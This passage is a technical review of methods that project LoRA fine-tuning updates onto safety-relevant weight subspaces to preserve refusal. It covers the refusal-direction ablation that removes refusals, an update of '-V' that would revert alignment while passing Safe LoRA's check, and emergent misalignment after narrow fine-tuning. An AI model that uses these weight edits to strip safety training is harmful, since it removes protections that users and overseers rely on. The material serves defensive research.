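# Projecting fine-tuning weight updates onto safety-relevant parameter subspaces

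## What fine-tuning changes and how safety is lost

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job or to give its answers a certain style. Most chat models that people fine-tune have already gone through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse requests for things like malware or bomb recipes. Fine-tuning often weakens those refusals, and it can do so even when the new data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken them.

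Some researchers try to repair the damage by looking for it in the model's weights. They subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after, choose a subspace of weight changes that they believe affects safety, and split the difference into the parts inside and outside that subspace. They then delete one of the parts, or use its size to estimate how much harm the training did. Safe LoRA, a much-cited example, derives its subspace from the difference between a safety-trained model's weights and those of its base model. Other researchers look for safety in the model's internal states as it processes a prompt, and much of the interest is in how the two approaches compare.

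### Weights and updates

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state or activation. Each layer changes these lists, largely by multiplying them by weight matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix $W$ turns a list $x$ of 4,096 numbers into another list of the same length, $Wx$. Hidden states differ from prompt to prompt, but the weights change only when someone trains the model again.

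Fine-tuning replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$. The matrix $\Delta W$ is the weight update, and it contains everything the training did to that matrix. In full fine-tuning every entry can move, which makes 16,777,216 adjustable numbers for a single matrix of this size. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper scheme called low-rank adaptation. It freezes $W$ and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices:

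$$\Delta W = BA$$

Here $B$ is 4,096 by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by 4,096, where the rank $r$ is small. At rank 8 the two matrices hold 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 of the full count. In practice a constant factor, $\alpha/r$, also scales the product. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model starts out unchanged. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ to run the model at its original speed, and can subtract $BA$ later.

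Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task takes only a low-rank change to its weights. For GPT-3, whose matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. LoRA is also practical for safety work because the update is a small, separate object that one can inspect and edit before merging it into the model.

### Subspaces and projection

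Most of the geometry rests on the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix $M$ into a sum of simple pieces:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i r_i^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the component of the input along a direction $r_i$, multiplies it by a number $\sigma_i \geq 0$ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The matrix scales inputs most along the input directions with the largest singular values. A LoRA update of rank 8 has at most eight singular values above zero.

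A two-dimensional example is enough to show the rest. The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

stretches vectors along $(1, 1)$ by 3 and leaves vectors along $(1, -1)$ at their old length, so its singular values are 3 and 1. If one direction has to stand for this matrix, it should be $(1, 1)$. The line through the origin in that direction is a subspace, meaning a set of vectors that one cannot leave by adding its members or rescaling them.

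On the line through the origin and $(1, 1)$, the nearest point to the vector $(3, 1)$ is $(2, 2)$. The remainder is $(1, -1)$, which is at a right angle to the line. From here on, "projection" means keeping $(2, 2)$ and "orthogonal projection" means keeping the remainder, although textbooks call both operations orthogonal projections, onto the line and onto its perpendicular. If $u$ is $(1, 1)$ scaled to length one and $I$ is the identity matrix, multiplying a vector by $uu^{\top}$ gives its projection and multiplying it by $I - uu^{\top}$ gives the remainder.

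The squared length of the original vector is 10, which splits into 8 for the part on the line and 2 for the rest, so the projection keeps 80% of the vector's energy. The same calculation applies to each column of a real weight update $\Delta W$, or to the whole matrix flattened into one vector. The update's energy is the sum of its squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm). The share kept means little without comparing it to what a random subspace would keep. A random subspace of $k$ dimensions out of $n$ keeps $k/n$ of the energy on average, so a random line in this two-dimensional example would keep half.

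### What "safety" means and how researchers score it

In most of this literature, safety means refusing harmful requests. The easiest way to score it is to search the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and count every answer without one as a successful attack. The attack success rate is then the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

String matching can mistake harmful answers for refusals and harmless answers for harmful ones. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a keyword list scored an answer as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal", although the answer explained how to smuggle illegal substances onto a commercial flight. The same list scored an article on vaccines and autism as harmful, although the article concluded that no link exists. String matching also counts an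 answer of pure noise, such as a row of hash signs, as a successful attack (*REFLECTOR*, 2026).

Lists of harmful words work no better than lists of apologies. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) describes a detector that gave a proper refusal a harm score of 30, partly because "address" in "I cannot address that request" was on the list. A dangerous answer that used none of the listed words would have scored 0, so the harm score can fall after a successful attack.

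Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge instead of matching keywords. GPT-4 was given the request, the answer and the developer's usage policy, and it scored harmfulness from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model fully does what the user asked). The researchers also reported a harmfulness rate, the share of answers scored 5. For a model trained on 100 harmful examples, the two methods agreed closely, at 91% by keywords and 92% by the judge. After harmless training, the rate was 45% by keywords but 32% by the judge. Some of that gap arises because the judge's rate counts only answers scored 5, but a crude score is most misleading for the mild safety losses that follow harmless training.

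The automated judges used to score safety also make mistakes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then gave one-letter answers to harmful requests, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these as unsafe. The harmfulness rate for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 27% to 49%. The researchers attribute such swings largely to lost coherence. They also compared Llama Guard with a separate judge of refusal and found that models often gave safe answers that were not refusals. For the smallest model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training.

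A smaller part of the literature instead uses "safety" to mean the absence of emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) use that term for broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrow bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes, and the model then praised Nazi ideology and gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. It did so in about 20% of answers to a chosen set of questions, compared with none before training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduced the effect in both models with full fine-tuning and in two very large Qwen models with LoRA.

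In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. Betley and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment, and discard answers that score below 50 for coherence.

Emergent misalignment and lost refusal are different failures. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code still mostly refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A weight subspace that protects refusal may therefore do nothing to prevent emergent misalignment.

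### How easily refusal goes

The founding result came in October 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat and tested them on 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate reached 50% with ten examples and 80% with fifty. Another ten examples, which contained no harmful content but trained the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent", raised GPT-3.5's rate nearly as much.

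The harmless datasets drew the most concern. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers, yet fine-tuning on them for one pass made models somewhat less safe.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

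Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to a greater loss of safety. Mixing refusals into the training data made GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model tested, safer but did not fully restore its original safety. This method doesn't require identifying a safety subspace, and any projection method should be compared with it.

Newer chat models show the same effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight of them on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, whereas GSM8K math problems and MedQA medical exam questions mostly had little effect. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose refusal fell by 23 to 35 points after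 GSM8K. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Changing only the random seed could shift compliance by as much as 26 points.

The evidence on whether fine-tuning on math data preserves safety is more mixed than those results suggest. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and found its refusals intact. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss for the same model after LoRA training on the same dataset. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their GSM8K version looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Differences this large between laboratories are a good reason to be wary of any defense that wins by a few points on a single benchmark.

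### The refusal direction

Refusal also has a geometry in the hidden states. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the hidden states for each group. They then took the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer, and at each of the template tokens that sit between the user's request and the model's answer. From these candidates they kept the one vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. A vector like this, linked to some behavior, is an activation direction. (Later work built similar "persona vectors" for character traits.)

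To remove the direction, they scaled $r$ to length one, written $\hat r$, and subtracted each hidden state's component along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$$

This is the operation that turned $(3, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$ above. It sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13 models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Adding $r$ to the hidden states instead made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

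The same edit can be made to the weights. Replacing every matrix $W$ that adds to the model's running hidden state with $W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W$ prevents the model from producing anything along $\hat r$, and Arditi and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to editing the hidden states. So at least one weight projection has a large and well-understood effect on refusal, although its direction came from activations. This does not establish that fine-tuning weakens refusal in the same way, or that a single direction fully explains refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, though steering along any of them produced much the same behavior.

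Cao and colleagues measured how harmless fine-tuning affects this geometry. They took the refusal direction from each original model, kept it fixed, and measured how well it still separated harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning. The median share of the separation that remained was 43% where refusal had weakened and 88% where it had held. A different direction, read at the end of the user's request, tracks whether the request is harmful, and it kept all of its separation in both groups. The tuned models therefore still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally, even where they refuse harmful ones less. The experiment cannot establish whether the change along the refusal direction causes the loss of refusal or only accompanies it.

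Weights can give a similar kind of reading, but it doesn't always change in proportion to safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved along a "danger" direction obtained by training on harmful data. The drift grew throughout, but as it rose from 0 to about 6, the model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Most of the drop, to below 1, came later, when the drift had already slowed.

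A measure can thus rise as safety falls and still be a poor gauge of how much safety is left. Deleting all of $\Delta W$ restores the model's original refusals, but it also removes what the model learned about the new task. Any geometric measure should therefore be judged on whether it predicts safety loss in models and datasets other than the ones its designers used, and whether acting on it prevents that loss without losing too much of the performance that fine-tuning was meant to add.

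## How a safety subspace is built and an update projected

Researchers have derived safety subspaces from the weight change that alignment training produces, from the activations that harmful prompts cause, and from how sensitive a loss is to each weight. Methods based on the weight change keep the part of an update inside their subspace, on the theory that the model stays aligned as long as its weights move in those directions. Methods based on activations or sensitivity keep the part outside their subspace, on the assumption that changes inside it could damage safety.

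"Projecting the update" can mean multiplying $\Delta W$ by a projector $P$ on the left or on the right. Multiplying on the left projects the columns of $\Delta W$, which restricts what the update can add to the layer's output. Multiplying on the right projects its rows, which restricts the inputs that the update responds to.

### The difference between a chat model and its base

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two published versions of one model. For each layer they compute the alignment matrix

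$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

In the usual setup, the aligned model is a chat model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the unaligned model is the base model it came from. The subtraction requires no data or training. But $V$ contains all the changes that turned the base model into an assistant, including those for instruction following and tone as well as refusal.

The next step turns $V$ into a matrix that can act on an update. Hsu and colleagues use the textbook formula for projecting onto the column space of $V$, which is the set of all outputs that $V$ can produce:

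$$\hat C = V (V^{\top} V)^{-1} V^{\top}$$

They then compare the update before and after projection, using the cosine between the two matrices treated as long vectors:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C \Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\, \lVert \hat C \Delta W\rVert_F}$$

If $\rho$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the projected update replaces the original one. Otherwise the layer keeps its original update. This test helps preserve performance on the new task, since projecting every layer would remove more of what the model had just learned. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, with 100 harmful examples mixed in, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices for projection. For a model trained only on harmful examples, they skipped the test and projected every adapted matrix.

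With a true projector, the projected part of the update is perpendicular to the remainder, so $\rho$ equals the length of the projected update divided by the length of the original, and $\rho^2$ is the share of the energy kept. A threshold of 0.5 would then select layers with less than a quarter of their energy inside the subspace, and a threshold of 0.35 those with less than about 12%.

Inverting $V^{\top}V$ for every layer is slow, so Hsu and colleagues also propose a shortcut:

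$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

The paper's overview of the method uses a faster matrix, which the paper presents as an approximation of the exact projector, although the two have very different effects. On the hardware used, the faster matrix took 0.0086 seconds per layer, compared with 2.17 for the exact projector.

### The exact formula usually removes nothing

Suppose $V$ is square and invertible. Then $(V^{\top}V)^{-1} = V^{-1}(V^{\top})^{-1}$, and the formula collapses:

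$$\hat C = V\, V^{-1} (V^{\top})^{-1} V^{\top} = I$$

The column space of an invertible matrix is the whole space, so every update lies inside it. Projection therefore changes nothing, so every layer has a cosine of 1 and no threshold below 1 selects a layer.

This is the normal case in Safe LoRA's main experiments, which adapt only the query and value matrices of the attention layers. In Llama-2-7B both are 4,096 × 4,096. A difference between two fully trained matrices of that size will almost always be invertible in the strict sense, because nothing in training forces an exact linear dependence among the 4,096 columns. In Llama-3-8B the value matrix is 1,024 × 4,096, so $V^{\top}V$ has no inverse, and the usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, gives the identity again if the 1,024 rows are independent. The formula would remove part of a typical update to a tall matrix, such as the 11,008 ×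 4,096 matrices in Llama-2-7B's feed-forward layers, where a random update would keep about 37% of its squared norm.

Yet Hsu and colleagues report a large effect for the exact version. After training on purely harmful data, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness score of 4.66 without a defense, 1.18 with $\hat C$ and 1.055 with $C$. If $\hat C$ were the identity, the score with $\hat C$ should have stayed at 4.66.

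Numerical rank might explain the gap. An invertible matrix can have many singular values close to zero, and forming $V^{\top}V$ squares them, so an inverse computed in 32-bit arithmetic can be badly wrong. A pseudo-inverse avoids this by treating singular values below some cutoff as zero and dropping their directions. The result is a true projection, but the cutoff determines what the "safety subspace" contains, and the published formula has no cutoff. One cannot tell what the score of 1.18 measures without knowing how many directions remain.

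The justification for the method adds another reading. Hsu and colleagues describe $V$ there as a single vector in the space of all $n \times n$ matrices. If one flattens $V$ into a vector and then applies the same projection formula, the result is

$$\frac{\langle V, \Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert V\rVert_F^2}\, V$$

which replaces every update with a rescaled copy of $V$. So the formula describes either one direction or all of them, depending on whether $V$ stands for a vector or a matrix, and neither makes a very useful safety subspace.

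### The fast version rescales every direction

The singular value decomposition shows what $C$ does. If $V = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i r_i^{\top}$, then

$$C = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lVert V\rVert_F}\, u_i u_i^{\top}$$

A projector multiplies the part of an update along each of its eigenvectors by 1 or 0. $C$ multiplies the part along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2 / \lVert V\rVert_F$, which can be any nonnegative number. Applying $C$ a second time rescales the update again, whereas projecting twice is the same as projecting once.

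A small example makes the difference concrete. Take

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and an update with a single column, $(0.2, 0.6)$. The Frobenius norm of $V$ is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.01} \approx 0.316$, so $C$ multiplies the first coordinate by $0.09/0.316 \approx 0.285$ and the second by $0.01/0.316 \approx 0.032$.

| Operation | Result | Length left | Cosine with original |
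|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, $\hat C$ | (0.2, 0.6) | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fast version, $C$ | (0.057, 0.019) | 9.5% | 0.60 |
| Projection onto the first axis | (0.2, 0) | 32% | 0.32 |
| Plain shrinking to the same length as $C$ | (0.019, 0.057) | 9.5% | 1.00 |

The fast version turns the update toward the direction in which alignment moved the weights most. It also removes more than 99% of the update's energy, including most of the part along that direction, which a projection would have kept whole. With a cosine threshold of 0.5, the method that projects onto the first axis would replace this update, because the cosine of 0.32 is too low, but the fast version would leave it at full size.

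The amount of shrinking also depends on the scale of $V$. Doubling every entry of $V$ doubles $C$, so the example would keep 19% of its length instead of 9.5%, even though the directions are the same. The cosine doesn't change, because multiplying $C$ by a constant has no effect on it.

For real layers the shrinking is probably severe. The average of $C$'s multipliers is its trace divided by the number of rows $n$. The trace of $VV^{\top}$ is $\lVert V\rVert_F^2$, so for a square matrix the average is

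$$\frac{\lVert V\rVert_F}{n} = \text{the root-mean-square entry of } V$$

Individual weights in models of this size are typically a few hundredths or less, and chat weights differ from base weights by less than that. If the typical difference were 0.001, the average multiplier would also be 0.001. Multipliers are larger in directions where $V$ has large singular values, but none can exceed $V$'s largest singular value. The fast version may therefore nearly delete the update in a layer that fails the test.

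The results on harmful data fit that reading. Hsu and colleagues report that with all adapters projected, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness score of 1.055 and an attack success rate of 3.03%, compared with 1.058 and 3.03% before any fine-tuning. Its score on a general test of conversation quality was 6.34, close to the original model's 6.31. The same numbers could result from removing only the harmful part of the update or from removing nearly all of it.

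The cosine test partly measures how uneven $V$'s singular values are, whatever the update looks like. If the entries of a large square $V$ were independent random numbers, a typical unrelated update would have a cosine of about 0.71 and would pass a threshold of either 0.35 or 0.5. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, report that the released implementation defaults to 0.5, and that a threshold of 0.35 selected so few matrices in their tests that the result hardly differed from ordinary LoRA.

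A deeper problem is that $V$ and $-V$ produce the same $C$ and the same $\hat C$. An update equal to $-V$ would turn the chat model back into its base model, removing alignment about as directly as possible. Yet an exact projection would keep all of this update, because it lies entirely in the column space of $V$. In the two-dimensional example, $-V$ has a cosine of 0.96 under the fast version and would pass unchanged. A rank-8 adapter can't reproduce all of $-V$, but it can reproduce the eight largest singular components, which would also pass.

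Hsu and colleagues tried another way of computing $V$ that raises the same issue. Instead of subtracting the base model from the chat model, they subtracted a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples, and got very similar harmfulness scores. This $V$ is a harmful update with its sign reversed, so its column space contains the directions in which harmful training moved the model, and Safe LoRA favors those directions. The similar scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety comes from staying inside the subspace, but they are what one would expect if most of the benefit came from shrinking the update.

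### Soft attenuation

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues keep the alignment matrix $V$ but replace the all-or-nothing step. Their method, CSULoRA, applies a true projector on each side of the update. It builds $P_L$ from enough of the leading output directions of $V$ to account for 95% of its energy, and builds $P_R$ from the leading input directions in the same way. Because the cutoff is explicit, the subspace doesn't automatically fill the whole space when $V$ is invertible.

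The two projectors split the update into four blocks. Writing $\bar P = I - P$,

$$\Delta W = P_L \Delta W P_R + P_L \Delta W \bar P_R + \bar P_L \Delta W P_R + \bar P_L \Delta W \bar P_R$$

The block $P_L \Delta W P_R$ reads from the alignment inputs and writes to the alignment outputs, so CSULoRA keeps it in full. Two blocks match on only one side and the last matches on neither. CSULoRA looks for a new update that stays close to the old one while paying a price for energy in those three blocks. Since the blocks are perpendicular to one another, the problem separates. For a block $D$ with penalty $\lambda$, one minimizes

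$$\tfrac12 \lVert X - D\rVert_F^2 + \tfrac12 \lambda \lVert X\rVert_F^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $X - D + \lambda X = 0$, so $X = D/(1+\lambda)$, which means each block shrinks by a constant factor.

The penalty depends on how large the block is compared with the part that CSULoRA keeps:

$$\lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{kept}} + 0.05\, E_{\text{total}}}$$

where each $E$ is the energy of a block or, for $E_{\text{total}}$, of the whole update. The small extra term stops the penalty from exploding when almost nothing lies inside the subspace. It also sets a limit on the shrinking. $\lambda_b$ can't exceed 20, so every block keeps at least 1/21 of its size, or about 4.8%.

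Applying the rule to the output side of the earlier example, with the first axis as the subspace, gives energies of 0.04 inside and 0.36 outside. The penalty is $0.36/(0.04 + 0.02) = 6$, so the outside coordinate shrinks to a seventh of its value, and $(0.2, 0.6)$ becomes about $(0.2, 0.086)$. The result has 34% of the original length, slightly more than a hard projection would leave. The actual 95% rule would keep both axes of this $V$, because the first accounts for only 90% of its energy, and the update would not change.

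The corrected matrix can have up to twice the rank of the original adapter because the blocks no longer share a common scale. CSULoRA therefore uses singular value decomposition to find the nearest matrix of the original rank and splits it back into two thin factors, so the final adapter is the same size as the original.

CSULoRA's algebra is cleaner than Safe LoRA's, and the result doesn't depend on the scale of $V$. But it still shrinks updates that have no special relation to safety. Suppose the subspace holds half the directions on each side. A random update would have about a quarter of its energy in each block, the three penalized blocks would be multiplied by 0.55, and the update would lose 53% of its energy. The two-sided projector also doesn't fix the sign problem, because an update that reverses alignment still lies almost entirely in the block that CSULoRA leaves unchanged. Marchenko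 Breneur and colleagues call the subspace only a proxy for safety, one that may be noisy and entangled with other things the model learned.

### Protecting the response to harmful prompts

Another approach starts from how the model processes the harmful prompts it refuses. If a layer produces the same outputs on these prompts after fine-tuning as before, the model should still refuse them, even if the layer's outputs on other prompts change.

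Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, build this into a method called GuardSpace. They run a few hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the activations entering each layer. These form the columns of a matrix $X$, with one column for each token. They then compute

$$XX^{\top} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i q_i^{\top}$$

The perpendicular directions $q_i$ are eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the total squared size of the activations along $q_i$. Where $\lambda_i$ is zero, the harmful prompts never use that direction. GuardSpace collects those unused directions into a matrix $\hat Q$ and forms the projector $P = \hat Q \hat Q^{\top}$. During training the adapter acts only through $P$:

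$$\Delta W = BAP, \qquad \Delta W X = BA(PX) = 0$$

This is null-space projection. However the training changes $B$ and $A$, the update adds nothing to the layer's output on the recorded activations.

Using the numbers from the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose every harmful activation is a multiple of $(1, 1)$ and one row of the update is $(3, 1)$. Without projection, that row would add 4 to the output for the input $(1, 1)$. Projecting it away from $(1, 1)$ leaves $(1, -1)$, which adds $1 - 1 = 0$. The projected row still adds 1 for an ordinary activation such as $(1, 0)$, so the layer can learn from inputs that differ from the harmful ones.

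Real activations rarely leave many directions completely unused. GuardSpace builds its projector from 520 prompts by default. At only eight tokens each they would supply 4,160 columns, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-2-7B hidden state. $XX^{\top}$ may then have no eigenvalue of exactly zero, in which case the literal rule gives $P = 0$ and the adapter can learn nothing. A working version needs to accept small eigenvalues too. If the update uses only directions with eigenvalues up to $\varepsilon$, the disturbance has a limit:

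$$\lVert \Delta W X\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert \Delta W q_i\rVert^2 \leq \varepsilon \lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2$$

A higher $\varepsilon$ leaves more room for the new task but weakens protection. Zhang and colleagues' published formula keeps only eigenvalues equal to zero, so it does not specify a value for $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee also covers only the recorded tokens. If every adapted layer satisfies $\Delta W X = 0$, the model's prediction for the first token of its answer to those prompts can't change. Later tokens and harmful prompts unlike the recorded ones produce activations that $X$ may not include. Coverage appears to matter in practice. When Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 120 prompts, the model gave unsafe answers about 25% of the time, compared with 4% to 6% with more than 220.

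The second part of GuardSpace sets the adapter's initial weights. Zhang and colleagues multiply the original weights by $XX^{\top}$ before decomposing them, which emphasizes what the layer does on harmful prompts. They freeze the leading components and build the initial adapter from the 128 smallest. They also replace the frozen weights with $W - BAP$, so that the full model behaves as before when training begins. The initialization needs the inverse of $XX^{\top}$, which doesn't exist when any eigenvalue is zero, so they add small positive numbers to the diagonal where necessary. The projector seems to provide most of the protection. In one test, removing it raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 52%, while removing the initialization raised it only to 5.2%.

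Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, also use activations from harmful prompts, but they protect the output side. They record around 300 harmful prompts together with safe responses, so their data include tokens from the refusals themselves. They then take the original layer's outputs, $WX$, and find the 32 directions along which those outputs are largest. With these directions as the columns of $U$, the update becomes

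$$\Delta W = (I - UU^{\top})BA$$

The update's contribution on harmful prompts, $\Delta W X$, can still be large, as long as it is perpendicular to the 32 protected directions. The algebra resembles the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues used to disable refusal, but SaLoRA applies it only to the update, so only the original weights determine the output along the safety directions.

Li and colleagues made two simplifications to reach this rule. They wanted the adapter's new output on harmful prompts to be perpendicular to the original output. Because the adapter changes throughout training, they instead looked for a fixed matrix that makes the original outputs as small as possible, which limits the overlap. A matrix of zeros would minimize those outputs but disable the adapter, so they assumed that the important safety outputs occupy only a few dimensions and fixed the number at 32.

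That number makes SaLoRA a very light restriction, since a random update in a 4,096-dimensional output space would keep 99.2% of its energy. If SaLoRA preserves refusals, it can't be simply because the projector shrinks the update. SaLoRA's adapters also start from different values than ordinary LoRA's, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the projector's effect. Li and colleagues derived the new starting values from the task data because they found that the projector made the new task harder to learn with the ordinary ones.

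### Protecting sensitive directions

Activations show which directions a layer uses, but not how much the final answer depends on them. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. A large eigenvalue means that a small weight change in the corresponding direction has a large effect on those probabilities.

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, estimate it from gradients:

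$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L\, \nabla L^{\top}\right]$$

They take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, enough to account for 80% of the total, and build a projector $P_A$ from them. This divides the update into a part that they consider critical to alignment and a part that they consider specific to the task:

$$\Delta W_A = P_A BA, \qquad \Delta W_T = (I - P_A)BA$$

AlignGuard-LoRA keeps $\Delta W_A$ but adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\rVert_F^2$ to the training loss, which discourages movement in sensitive directions without preventing it. A separate, usually weaker penalty keeps $\Delta W_T$ stable.

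AlignGuard-LoRA gives an example with $F = \operatorname{diag}(9, 1)$. The first direction accounts for 90% of the trace, so it passes the 80% threshold alone. For the update $(0.2, 0.6)$, the Fisher-weighted penalty on the first coordinate is $9 \times 0.2^2 = 0.36$. The second coordinate is three times as large and would have the same penalty, $1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.36$, but AlignGuard-LoRA doesn't apply it because that coordinate lies outside the protected direction.

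The loss $L$ in this construction is the loss on the new task, so the sensitive directions are the ones that matter most for learning that task, and the formula contains no measure of refusal. To connect these directions to refusal, Das and colleagues made artificial updates along each eigenvector and measured refusal on a set of harmful prompts. Refusal changed more along directions with larger eigenvalues. This is weaker support than it may appear, because a step in a direction that strongly alters the model's outputs should disturb many behaviors at once. A convincing test would compare the loss of refusal with the loss of some unrelated ability. The paper also places safety in "low-curvature regions" in one passage and in high-curvature directions in another, and a method that protects high-curvature directions depends on the second claim.

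The dimensions are also unclear. If $F$ covers all the weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has more than 16 million rows, far too many to decompose directly. Das and colleagues say that in practice each layer's $F$ is only $r \times r$, with $r$ equal to 64 or 128. A projector of that size could act between the two adapter factors, but it can't multiply $BA$ from the left as the formula requires. So we can't tell from the formula which directions the working version protects.

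One of the other penalties does nothing as defined. AlignGuard-LoRA charges for the squared cosine between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$, to keep the two parts from interfering. But they are complementary projections of the same matrix, so their inner product is

$$\langle P_A BA,\ (I - P_A)BA\rangle_F = 0$$

for every possible $B$ and $A$. The penalty is always zero and so is its gradient. Das and colleagues nevertheless report that removing it increased the loss of alignment by 11.4%. As with Safe LoRA's exact projector, the experiment shows an effect where the algebra predicts none, and either the code differs from the formula or the difference comes from something else, such as variation between runs.

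### Inside, outside, and how much

The five constructions disagree about what to keep, and the disagreement goes beyond labels.

| Method | Source of the directions | Side of the update | What it keeps | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Chat weights minus base weights | Output | The inside, rescaled in the fast version | After training |
| CSULoRA | Chat weights minus base weights | Both | All of the inside, some of the outside | After training |
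| GuardSpace | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | Input | The outside | During training |
| SaLoRA | Layer outputs on harmful prompts with safe responses | Output | The outside | During training |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | Gradients of the task loss | Output, as written | The outside, and the inside at a cost | During training |

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both act on a layer's outputs, so they are directly comparable. If alignment training mostly changed the weights along the output directions that the model uses when it refuses, Safe LoRA would keep the part of a new update along those directions and SaLoRA would remove it. Both methods can be right about which directions to keep or remove only if their subspaces differ, for example because $V$ mostly reflects instruction following. If the subspaces coincide, at least one method must work for some reason other than its choice of directions.

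The obvious candidate is the size of the update. Any operation that deletes most of the update should restore most of the original refusals, even if the directions it removes are poorly chosen. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA act after training, so no further training can compensate for what they remove. GuardSpace, SaLoRA and AlignGuard-LoRA constrain the update during training, when the optimizer can take larger steps in the directions still allowed. Their final updates could be as large as ordinary ones, or larger, so one has to measure the size after training rather than infer it from the projector.

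Two controls separate the effect of the projected update's size from that of its direction. In the worked example, the fast version of Safe LoRA turned $(0.2, 0.6)$ into $(0.057, 0.019)$. The first control shrinks the original update to the same length but keeps its direction, giving $(0.019, 0.057)$. If a model with this update refuses as often as one with the projected update, the alignment matrix has contributed nothing beyond a small multiplier. The second control stretches the projected update back to the original length, giving $(0.6, 0.2)$, and tests whether the new direction is still safe at full strength. A further check replaces the subspace with a random one that removes the same amount of energy, to test whether the choice of directions matters.

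## What curvature theory predicts about projection

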